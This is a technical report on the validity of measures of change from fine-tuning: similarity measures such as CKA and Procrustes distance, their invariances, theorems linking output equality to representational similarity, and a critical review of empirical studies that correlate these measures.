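Campbell and Fiske list three reasons why two methods of measuring the same trait might not correlate: both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Low correlations elsewhere in the matrix don't help much in choosing among these explanations. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two tools that build psychological profiles from text and found an average correlation of 0.06 between their scores for the same trait. Correlations between different traits were about as low, which the paper takes as a sign that neither tool confuses one trait with another, but random scores would also produce low correlations.

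Psychologists have long disagreed about what a construct is, and so about whether a trait has to be a single thing. Denny Borsboom's causal account holds that a test measures something only if that thing exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Two valid measures of the same thing should then correlate, apart from noise and method effects, because they share a cause. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's older nomological account defines a construct by its place in a network of expected relations, so a measure of refusal is valid if it relates to other measures as the theory of refusal predicts.

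Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers the nomological account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Interpretability research might supply the missing causes, but Freiesleben notes that it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to define them. Freiesleben replies that giving more tests to a language model is much easier than giving them to the same group of people.

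The causal account is more likely to hold for fine-tuning than for general capabilities, because the researcher controls a cause. If a researcher adds refusal examples to some runs and not to others, differences between the two groups come from those examples. That doesn't prove that one internal change caused the differences on every measure of refusal. The examples might teach the model to recognise dangerous requests and, separately, to begin its replies with an apology, and each measure might detect only one of these.

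Some useful scores combine measurements that have no common cause. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's condition. Heart rate and muscle tone don't need to correlate for the total to be informative. A "change in safety" after fine-tuning may well be a similar composite of refusal, bias, privacy and other things that training can affect separately. Weak correlations between those parts would then not be evidence against the instruments.

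This doesn't make every low correlation acceptable. Two nurses who count the same baby's heartbeats should still agree, and so should two methods that measure the same component of a safety score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) shows how to check whether a total score reflects a single trait. It examines the one score that HELM Safety, a public evaluation suite, reports for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. If harmful refusal alone drives the responses, one dimension should account for most of the pattern of passes and failures, and two models with the same overall refusal ability should do equally well on any given request. If they don't, the score is a blend, though claims about particular behaviours within it may still hold. Before filling in a matrix for fine-tuning, a researcher can apply the same check to each trait's prompts and split any trait that turns out to be a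 blend.

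## What mathematics says about when measures must agree

Some disagreements between measures follow from their definitions, so a researcher can predict them before training any models. For example, CKA can fall even when a model's outputs haven't changed. In a table of correlations, this would look like poor convergence between CKA and output divergence, even though both measurements are correct.

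### What each measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a transformation of the activations if the transformation leaves the measure's score unchanged, so the measure can't detect it. Some transformations are special cases of others. Reordering the neurons (a permutation) is a kind of rotation, if reflections count as rotations. A rotation is a kind of invertible linear map, which multiplies every activation vector by a matrix that another matrix can undo. Invertible linear maps can also stretch some directions more than others, which rotations can't.

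Klabunde and colleagues list the invariances of more than thirty measures. The table gives the invariances of five measures, three of which this report has not yet introduced. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the base model's coordinates and the weighted sum of the fine-tuned model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Mean CCA is the average of these correlations. SVCCA is the same average, computed after discarding directions with little variance. Neighbour overlap is the share of each input's nearest neighbours that are the same in both models.

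| Measure | Ignores reordering and rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores adding a constant vector | Ignores every invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | no |
| Neighbour overlap | yes | yes | depends on how one measures distance | no |

SVCCA has a "no" in the last column because, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes, a linear map can change which directions SVCCA discards.

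A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs give the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero, so they are already centred. Now triple the first coordinate, and divide by three every output weight that multiplies it. If one token's output weights were (6, 1), they become (2, 1), and the first input still gives that token a logit of 6, since 2 × 3 = 6 × 1. Every logit is the same as before, so the KL divergence is zero. But linear CKA, in an equivalent form that is easier to compute here, is

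$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert R^\top R'\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^\top R'\rVert_F} = \frac{6^2+2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{18^2+2^2}} \approx 0.78$$

The Procrustes distance is 2.83. Mean CCA is still 1, because each new coordinate correlates perfectly with the old one. A linear probe refitted to the new activations does as well as before, if the fitting doesn't penalise large weights. A probe trained on the base model and reused without refitting would go wrong, because it would count the first coordinate three times. The weights have also changed, and *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) criticises metrics computed from weights alone because they are not invariant to such rewritings.

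CKA can fall much further than 0.78. Stretching one of $D$ equally active coordinates can lower it almost to $1/\sqrt{D}$ but no further, and that limit is 0.71 for two coordinates and about 0.03 for a thousand. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function, and that duplicating neurons is enough to cause this. Activity that later layers don't use has a similar effect. According to a calculation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding strong irrelevant noise to a copy of a representation lowers CKA to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the original occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

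*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA and neighbour overlap can also disagree whenever distances change in size but keep their order. Suppose a single neuron gives three inputs the activations 0, 1 and 3, and fine-tuning changes the 3 to 10. Every input keeps the same nearest neighbour, but CKA is 0.94 rather than 1.

Researchers don't agree on which invariances a measure should have. One argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer could undo any of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that no measure that ignores these maps gives meaningful results when the representation has more dimensions than there are inputs. This is because a linear map can carry any set of linearly independent vectors onto any other set of the same size. With 480 inputs, as in the flood study's probes,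 and vectors thousands of numbers long, mean CCA would be 1 for almost any two models. Mean CCA needs many more inputs than dimensions to be useful.

### Different outputs and different representations

Two models with the same final vectors and the same final layer must give the same outputs, so if their outputs differ, their representations or final layers must differ too. Klabunde and colleagues stress that two models can also reach similar outputs through dissimilar representations, and conclude that one can't generally expect measures of representations to correlate with measures of outputs. A low correlation between geometry and outputs is therefore unsurprising in a matrix that has them as its traits.

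*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) offers a reason for the asymmetry. It treats representational similarity as similarity on the most demanding task possible, which is to reconstruct the input. Representations that preserve the same information about the input will support the same predictions on any easier task. But models that agree on an easier task may have thrown away different irrelevant details. Two models could refuse exactly the same requests while only one still carries information about who was asking. (Work on unlearning has a related theorem, that forgetting in the outputs doesn't imply forgetting in the representations.)

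The direction that does hold guarantees a difference in the representations, but the chosen measure may be invariant to that difference. In the four-input example, suppose fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates and leaves the output weights at (6, 1). The first input's logit drops from 6 to 1, yet CKA and mean CCA are both 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, because a swap is a permutation. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes the general point that transformations that leave a similarity score at its maximum can greatly change how well the network performs.

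Invariance to rotation makes most sense for networks trained separately, because their neurons have no common order. A fine-tuned model keeps the base model's coordinates, so a researcher can also compare the two models' activations directly, with no rotation. In the swapped example, the direct distance is 2.83.

Agreement between outputs also depends on the inputs. Two models may give the same answers on a test set because the questions are easy, but differ on unusual inputs.

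### When equal outputs do settle the matter

In one important case, equal outputs constrain the representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models that compute the logit of token $y$ as $f(x)^\top g(y)$. In a language model, $f(x)$ is the final vector for the text $x$, and $g(y)$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Both have $M$ dimensions. If two such models give identical probabilities for every text and token, and the first meets a "diversity" condition, their final vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map.

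The diversity condition requires a model's vectors to vary in every direction of its $M$-dimensional space. Subtracting the vector of one reference token $y_0$ from the other token vectors must give $M$ linearly independent differences, and the same must hold for the final vectors. This requires more tokens than dimensions, which language models usually have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens.

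The proof is short. The logarithm of $p(y\mid x)/p(y_0\mid x)$ is a difference of two logits, because the softmax's denominator cancels. If the probabilities are equal, so are these differences:

$$f(x)^\top\big(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)^\top\big(g'(y_i)-g'(y_0)\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,M$$

Let $L$ be the matrix whose columns are the first model's $M$ token differences, and $L'$ the same for the second. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. Diversity makes $L$ invertible, so

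$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$$

$A$ is invertible, by a similar argument from the diversity of the final vectors. In the tripled-coordinate example, $A$ divides the first coordinate by three.

So when the outputs are exactly equal, mean CCA at the last layer must be 1, but CKA and Procrustes distance can still change. The theorem covers only the last layer, and the corresponding question for earlier layers is open.

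### Nearly equal outputs

A fine-tuned model's outputs are never exactly equal to the base model's. One might hope that a very small KL divergence would at least make the final vectors nearly the same up to a linear map, but Nielsen and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They construct a counterexample in four steps:

1. Take a model in which every token vector has the same length $\rho$, and each final vector points closer to one token's vector than to any other's. The final vectors then form clusters, one for each favoured token.
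2. Build a second model by permuting the token vectors, so that some tokens exchange places.
3. Move each cluster along with its token, keeping the lengths of the final vectors and their angles to the favoured token's vector.
4. Increase $\rho$ in both models and leave the final vectors alone.

As $\rho$ grows, both models assign nearly all their probability to the same token for each input, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero. The final vectors don't change, and with a suitable permutation, no linear map takes one set to the other. In two dimensions, for example, a linear map can keep or reverse the order of four clusters around a circle, but it can't swap just two neighbours.

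In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 nats at $\rho = 3$ to 0.037 at $\rho = 9$ and 0.0001 at $\rho = 18$. Mean CCA never rose above 0.001, so the representations had almost no linear relationship.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in two image classifiers trained on the same data. The cluster for "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one classifier and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The mean CCA between their representations was 0.55, although their test losses were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.18). This shows that similar performance doesn't imply similar representations. It doesn't show that a small KL divergence also fails to imply them, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1 nats. Their final vectors also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for the clusters.

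KL divergence fails here because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises one token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand and scales the others down so that the total is still one. That token's logit rises by about 2.3 relative to the rest, but the KL divergence is only 0.000007 nats. Most of the vocabulary has a tiny probability at any position, so many logits can change in this way.

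A distance that gives unlikely tokens more weight does better. The main term in the one that Nielsen and colleagues propose is, for each token $y$,

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y_0\mid x)$. The distance is the largest such term over tokens, or over inputs in a matching version, with two small further terms. If it is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. In the simulation the distance stayed near 1.32 while KL vanished. But the bound has content only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.00012, and even the two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply.

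The following year Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this with a simpler quantity. The logit distance $d$ is the root mean square distance between the two models' logits, after subtracting each model's average logit for each input. They prove that

$$\text{mean CCA} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the $M$ directions they occupy. If the logits hardly vary in one of those directions, $\mu$ is tiny and the guarantee is weak.

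KL divergence can bound the logit distance too, provided no token's probability falls below some floor $\tau$. Then $d^2$ is at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A researcher who measured a KL divergence of 0.037 could therefore conclude only that $d^2$ is below a bound of about 870,000 or more.

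In an experiment in the 2026 paper, outputs and probes gave different results. A teacher network learned to classify bird images by species and also to encode an attribute such as crest colour. Student networks then learned to imitate the teacher's species predictions.

| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy, linear probe | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
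| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 0.03 on the attribute, so the KL student had lost nearly all of what a linear probe could read from the teacher. Poor optimisation may explain some of this gap, because the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence than the KL student. Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

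### When both models share a starting point

In these counterexamples, the two models can be unrelated. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base, which rules out some of the counterexamples.

Many LoRA runs leave the unembedding matrix frozen. In the proof above, $L$ and $L'$ are then the same matrix, so $A$ is the identity and models with equal outputs have equal final vectors. For such models, CKA, Procrustes distance and mean CCA must all show no change at the last layer. If training changes the unembedding matrix only slightly, $A$ stays close to the identity unless $L$ is nearly singular.

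Freezing the unembedding matrix also rules out the permuted construction, which requires tokens to exchange vectors. If the matrix is trainable, such an exchange is possible in principle, but nothing in ordinary fine-tuning encourages it. The construction relies on a weakness of KL divergence that remains when the matrix is frozen, because training can still move final vectors in directions that mostly affect unlikely tokens.

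The tripled coordinate is still possible at earlier layers, where training can adjust the weights on both sides. Plain gradient descent is unlikely to produce it, because the loss is constant along such a rescaling, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Weight decay, random noise and optimisers that adjust the step for each weight can all cause some drift. If the drift is small, CKA changes only slightly. A lemma in *POUR* (2025) shows this for mildly uneven stretching, and in the four-input example a stretch of 10% instead of 200% gives a CKA of 0.996.

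Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, modified representations to change CKA while maintaining the network's behaviour. They found this easy in many cases and called for caution with measures such as CKA. Later work has mostly strengthened their point. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, took a network trained to recognise handwritten digits and changed its hidden activations until a plot of them resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels on the training set stayed the same. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* reports a more favourable result for CKA, which could distinguish a layer reset to its initial values from one given new random values. However, CKA still predicted test accuracy less well than Jensen-Shannon divergence did.

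*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) tests the shared starting point most directly. Its algorithm starts from a trained network and finds directions in which small weight changes barely affect the outputs. It takes a small step in one of these directions, corrects any change in the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent, and repeats. In small recurrent networks trained on a memory task, undirected walks of this kind produced representations that differed from the original, by CKA, about as much as those of independently trained networks did. Walks steered to lower CKA changed the representations much more while moving the weights less. In image models, the method found representations that differed more from the original than those of any independently trained model in the comparison.

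Starting from the same weights therefore does not guarantee similar representations, even when the outputs match. But the largest changes came from an algorithm that deliberately searched for them, which fine-tuning does not do. Some of the altered networks also turned out to function differently. One was less able to recover when Huang and colleagues disturbed its activations, and another's memory drifted over longer periods than it had been trained on.

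Noise may also limit how much of this freedom ordinary training uses. Braun and colleagues show that, in two-layer linear networks, the task and data determine how the solutions most robust to random errors in the weights arrange inputs. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data imposes this limit.

### Disagreements that indicate no fault

Researchers can also use theory to find faulty measurements. If the unembedding matrix is frozen and the logits are identical, a CKA of 0.95 at the last layer must be a mistake. A likely cause is that the researcher recorded the vectors before the model's final rescaling step, which removes differences in their length.

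Each disagreement below can occur even when every instrument works correctly. Seeing one doesn't prove that the listed change took place, so it's worth checking for that change directly.

| Result | A change that would produce it |
|---|---|
| CKA falls, but outputs and mean CCA stay the same | Uneven stretching that the next layer's weights undo |
| CKA falls at a middle layer, but outputs stay the same | Strong new activity in directions that later layers ignore |
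| CKA falls, but nearest neighbours stay the same | Distances between inputs change in size but keep their order |
| Procrustes distance rises, but CKA stays at 1 | Uniform scaling, or a constant vector added to every activation |
| Outputs change, but CKA and mean CCA stay at 1 | Rotation or reordering that later weights don't undo, or a change in the output weights alone |
| Weights change, but outputs stay the same | Reordering or rescaling of neurons, with matching changes in the next layer |
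| The base model's probe fails, but a refitted probe works | An invertible linear map of the activations |
| KL divergence is near zero, but the logit distance is large | Changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens |
| Outputs match on the test set, but representations differ | A different internal solution, which may behave differently on other inputs |

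## Correlations between measures across many models

Four studies supply some of the entries in a multitrait-multimethod matrix for fine-tuning. One correlates measures across pairs of fine-tuned models, two across training runs, and one across the layers within each model. Two measures can correlate strongly across one kind of case and hardly at all across another, so the meaning of a correlation depends on what varied.

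### Runs that differ only in their random seed

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 neural network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. The language models are BERT and ALBERT, older models that only turn text into vectors, and SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that generates text. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned all three on SST2 (classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

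Two of the benchmark's six tests compare representations with outputs. The basic protocol trains ten models per dataset that differ only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. Each pair gets a similarity score for the final hidden layer and a score for how much the outputs differ. The test result is the rank correlation between the two scores, signed so that a positive number means that models with less similar representations also have less similar outputs. There are three ways to measure the difference in outputs, and CKA's results depend heavily on the choice:

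| Model and task | Difference in accuracy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Share of answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ALBERT, SST2 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| SmolLM2, SST2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

For BERT on SST2, CKA correlates with output divergence but not with the difference in accuracy. This makes sense if the models get the same number of sentences right but fail on different ones. For ALBERT on the same task, however, the accuracy difference gives the highest correlation of the three. On MNLI, CKA is unrelated to the share of answers on which BERT models differ, but fairly strongly related to that share for ALBERT models. So no single correlation between geometry and outputs can be entered in the matrix.

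Some of this scatter is probably noise. The SST2 validation set has 872 sentences, so one percentage point of accuracy is fewer than nine answers. Models that differ only in their seeds may not differ by much more than this, and unreliable accuracy differences would correlate poorly with any measure. The 45 pairs also come from only ten models, so one unusual model affects nine pairs.

Fine-tuning changes BERT relatively little, so Klabunde and colleagues started each BERT run from a different pretrained copy. The differences between their BERT models therefore partly date from pretraining. ALBERT and SmolLM2 each had one starting point. All the rows show which pairs of fine-tuned models differ more, not how far a fine-tuned model is from its own base model. An auditor who wants to know how far one run moved a model has to assume that the same relationship holds between that model and its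 base.

The benchmark treats output differences as a ground truth that a good similarity measure should match. This is reasonable for many uses, but it lowers the score of a measure that correctly detects different representations behind the same outputs. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these are correlations between different traits, so a high one favours CKA only if the measure is meant to stand in for outputs.

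The same question arises with newer measures designed for the benchmark. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, start from the centred table $\tilde K$ that CKA uses and turn it into the transition matrix of a random walk between inputs:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha\tilde K$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\alpha$ is small enough to keep every entry of $P$ at or above zero. Each row sums to one, so the entries can serve as the probabilities of stepping from one input to another. One new measure compares the walks after $t$ steps, using $P^t$. Another multiplies the matrices of several layers together, so that it compares whole networks and not single layers. Khandait and Gerken report better results than any earlier measure on the accuracy and output tests for both language and vision models.

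It's possible to work out what the extra steps do. The rows and columns of $\tilde K$ sum to zero, so all the cross terms vanish and

$$P^t = \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha^t\tilde K^t$$

The measure then removes the constant part and ignores scale, which leaves ordinary CKA with $\tilde K^t$ in place of $\tilde K$. In ordinary CKA, a direction with ten times the variance of another gets 100 times the weight, and with $t = 2$ it gets 10,000 times the weight. This weighting may well help to predict the outputs of a classifier, whose final layer probably depends on a few strong directions. But the measure would barely detect a fine-tuning change in a weak direction, even one that matters.

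### Runs that differ in learning rate

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), a small single-author preprint, found a far higher correlation between CKA and a measure of ability. CLIP matches images with text, so it can sort images into categories without training for that task (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning CLIP for one task usually damages this ability. Xia asked whether measurements on a few hundred unlabelled images could predict the damage.

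The main experiment has 48 runs: two tasks (land use in satellite images and breeds of pets), full fine-tuning or LoRA, four learning rates, and three seeds. The outcome is retention, the percentage of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 image categories, that remains after fine-tuning. A second set of 48 runs used two new tasks, textures and traffic signs, to check the conclusions. These are the rank correlations with retention:

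| Measure of change from the original model | First 48 runs | Second 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Shift in the output vectors | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Change in attention entropy, ignoring its sign | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Change in attention entropy, with its sign | 0.36 | 0.31 |

CKA is the only similarity score here, so its positive correlation means the same thing as the negative correlations for measures of change. Attention entropy describes how widely the model spreads its attention over the patches of an image:

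$$H = -\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the share of attention on patch $j$. Xia expected harmful fine-tuning to concentrate attention and lower the entropy. In fact some runs raised it and others lowered it, and either could go with heavy forgetting.

Most of the gap between 0.96 and 0.36 comes from the sign. Without the sign, attention entropy does about as well as weight change in the first set of runs. The sign seems to contain information about the task. In the second set, the late layers spread attention more widely in seven of eight configurations for textures, which fill the whole image, and in none of eight for traffic signs. Xia had predicted both results. So the signed score mixes the amount of change with where the useful part of an image is, and only the amount has much to do with forgetting.

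Even ignoring the sign, attention entropy can change by nearly the same amount in models that retain very different shares of their zero-shot accuracy. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ raised attention entropy by 0.99%, and LoRA at $10^{-4}$ raised it by 0.98%. Full fine-tuning retained 41% of the zero-shot accuracy and LoRA retained 86% (each figure is an average over three seeds). CKA did distinguish the two, at 0.80 for full fine-tuning and 0.90 for LoRA.

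The almost perfect correlation between CKA and forgetting in this table may partly reflect the learning rates, which cover a 33-fold range. A higher learning rate tends to increase every kind of change. In three of the four combinations of task and training method, retention fell with every increase in the learning rate. For full fine-tuning on satellite images, it fell from 55.0% to 3.7%. In those three combinations, the learning rate alone would rank average retention perfectly, even though it is a training setting and not a measurement of the trained model.

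Comparing runs within one task and method doesn't remove this common cause, because each combination still contains all four learning rates. Within these combinations, the average correlation is 0.79 for CKA and 0.39 for signed entropy. After the first of six epochs (passes through the training data), CKA's correlation with final retention was already 0.959. Xia attributes this to the order of the runs settling early, which one would expect if settings chosen before training determine both CKA and retention.

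The learning rate doesn't explain everything, however. The LoRA runs in the example above forgot less than the full fine-tuning runs despite a learning rate ten times as high, and CKA ranked them correctly. Weight change sometimes fails to predict retention where CKA might succeed. Training only the last layer block at $10^{-4}$ changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at $3\times10^{-5}$ did, but retained 83.8% of the zero-shot accuracy, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning. So it matters where the weights change as well as how much. But 16 distinct configurations are too few to establish that CKA predicts retention better than weight change does.

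A partial correlation that controls for learning rate and method would help, and many seeds at one setting would be better still, though three are too few. The closest test in the preprint chooses between runs that did about equally well on the satellite task. Picking a run at random would retain 41.2% on average, while the run with the best CKA retained 50.1% and the run with the smallest shift in output vectors retained 56.9%. CKA helps here, but much less than a correlation of 0.96 would suggest.

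CKA's correlations with outputs were between −0.06 and 0.66 across models that differed only in seed, and about 0.95 across models that also differed in learning rate and method. The two studies also used different models and outcomes, so this is not a controlled comparison. But correlations usually grow when the models vary more, so CKA's correlations across ordinary runs of the same recipe will probably be closer to the first range.

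### Agreement between measures of geometry

To test convergent validity, the matrix must include different methods of measuring the same trait. Some of the benchmark's 24 measures are almost the same method under two names, and others behave differently despite having nearly the same name, so the names are not a reliable guide to which methods are distinct.

Two of the measures are versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether both sets of activations are first scaled to the same overall size. Klabunde and colleagues tested them on BERT models trained on correct labels, mostly random labels or entirely random labels, with five models in each group. With a good measure, models from the same group should come out as more similar than models from different groups. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and random ratings would give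 about 0.29. The version without rescaling scored 0.86 and the version with rescaling 0.49, so the overall size of the activations seems to carry information about how much a model had memorised.

The ranking reverses for GraphSAGE, a network that classifies items in a graph (here, images from the photo site Flickr). The rescaled version correlated at 0.63 with output divergence, and the other version at −0.18. An audit that reports Procrustes distance should therefore state the preprocessing, because the name alone doesn't fully specify the method.

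The angular distance, by contrast, got exactly the same results as the rescaled Procrustes distance. After rescaling, both depend only on $s = \lVert R^\top R'\rVert_*$, the sum of the singular values of $R^\top R'$:

$$d_{\text{Procrustes}} = \sqrt{2-2s}, \qquad d_{\text{angular}} = \arccos s$$

Both measures fall as $s$ rises, so they always rank pairs in the same order. Their rank correlation in a matrix would therefore be perfect, but it would not be evidence that either measure is valid.

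No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Even on BERT, it did poorly on some tests. It scored 0.59 on the random-label test and 0.38 on a test of whether a measure can distinguish models that rely to different degrees on a misleading shortcut in the data. The two tests have the same chance level.

Measures appear to converge much better in a study of fine-tuning itself. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) reports 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models are transformers, and the others are Mamba and RWKV, which process text step by step without attention. After each run, Billa gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 290 inputs and measured how much the activations had changed at seven depths. If a straight line fitted to the seven values has a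 positive slope, the change tends to grow towards the output. Billa reports a positive slope by both CKA and Procrustes distance in 189 of 190 standard runs.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because almost all the slopes were positive. If each measure gives a positive slope in 189 of 190 runs, the two must agree on the sign in at least 188, even if their exceptions are unrelated. The printed profiles contain one more exception than the paper counts. For Pythia-160m, trained to predict the next word with its normalisation parameters frozen, a line fitted to the Procrustes values has a slope of +0.09, while one fitted to the CKA values has a slope of −0.03.

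The two measures also use the same activations from the same inputs, averaged over tokens in the same way. After centring and rescaling, Procrustes distance depends on the sum of the singular values of $R^\top R'$, and the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. Comparing the two measures is therefore closer to a test of reliability than to a test of validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum. If the 290 inputs were a poor choice, both measures would go wrong. Billa checked this for BERT-base with random Wikipedia sentences, and the slopes for five training objectives were in the same order.

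A positive slope can also be a poor summary of how change varies with depth. Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, an objective that pulls two encodings of the same sentence together and pushes those of different sentences apart. The CKA-based change (1 − CKA) was 0.02 at the first depth, between 0.86 and 0.92 at the next five, and 0.35 at the last. The Procrustes values follow the same pattern. Both slopes are positive, even though the final layer changed much less than the middle layers on both measures.

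Using CKA, Billa concludes that 98% to 100% of the total change in GPT-2 and OPT happens at the final layer, but the same calculation with the printed Procrustes values gives different shares. The table uses the standard run in which each model continued its original training task.

| Model | Final layer's share, by CKA | Final layer's share, by Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 100% | 56% |
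| GPT-2 medium | 99% | 62% |
| Pythia-160m | 59% | 28% |
| BERT-base | 44% | 27% |

OPT and GPT-2 still concentrate more of their change in the final layers than the other two models do. But the share in those layers drops from nearly all of the change to somewhat more than half, which could affect which layers someone chooses to inspect or freeze.

One possible reason is the extra weight that CKA gives to strong directions. Suppose that one direction holds 92% of a layer's variance and doesn't change, while fine-tuning replaces the other 8% with completely unrelated activity. The rescaled Procrustes distance is then $\sqrt{2 - 2\times0.92} = 0.40$. CKA is at least

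$$\frac{0.92^2}{0.92^2+0.08^2} \approx 0.992$$

so the change by CKA is less than 0.01. OPT has values like these. In one run, the Procrustes distance just before the final layer was 0.395 and the CKA-based change was 0.004. In a BERT-base run with a similar Procrustes distance of 0.410, the CKA-based change was 0.134. A researcher who compared OPT with BERT by CKA alone would therefore conclude that OPT had hardly changed at that depth.

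Billa found an even larger disagreement between measures of how far a new training objective is from the original one. These measures need no training because they compare gradients, the directions in which each objective would push the final layer. BERT's original objective is to fill in masked words, and one of the new objectives is to fill in masked spans. The average gradients of these two were almost parallel, with a cosine distance of 0.028. Comparing the gradients example by example with Procrustes gave a distance of 1.318, close to the maximum of 1.414. CKA gave exactly 0, meaning no similarity, for every pair of objectives in every model. After training, the depth profile for masked spans closely resembled the one for masked words, so cosine distance was the best predictor in this case.

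### Making the updates equal

Even if CKA and Procrustes distance agreed perfectly, they couldn't explain why later layers change more. It may be that later layers hold the information a new task needs to alter. Or training may simply make larger updates there, since those layers are closer to the output, where training computes the error. Billa tested this by rescaling the update to each layer after every training step, so that

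$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert} = 0.001$$

for every layer $\ell$. The direction of each update stays the same and only its size changes. These are the Procrustes slopes for models that continued their original training task:

| Model | Type of layer | Standard training | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
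| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In a sequential layer, attention runs first and passes its result to the MLP. In a parallel layer, both take the same input and the layer adds their outputs. Among the small models, the pattern persists more strongly in those with sequential layers. It disappears completely in Pythia-160m but not in the larger Pythia, so layer type can't fully explain the difference. The objective also matters, since with SimCSE the slope fell from 0.849 to −0.006 in GPT-2 and from 0.332 to −0.233 in OPT-125m.

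The result for Pythia-160m matters for interpreting any correlation across layers. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and activation similarity in OLMo2-13B. Larger updates might cause larger changes in activations, or something about the later layers might increase both. Only an experiment that changes the updates can distinguish these explanations, and the answer apparently depends on the model.

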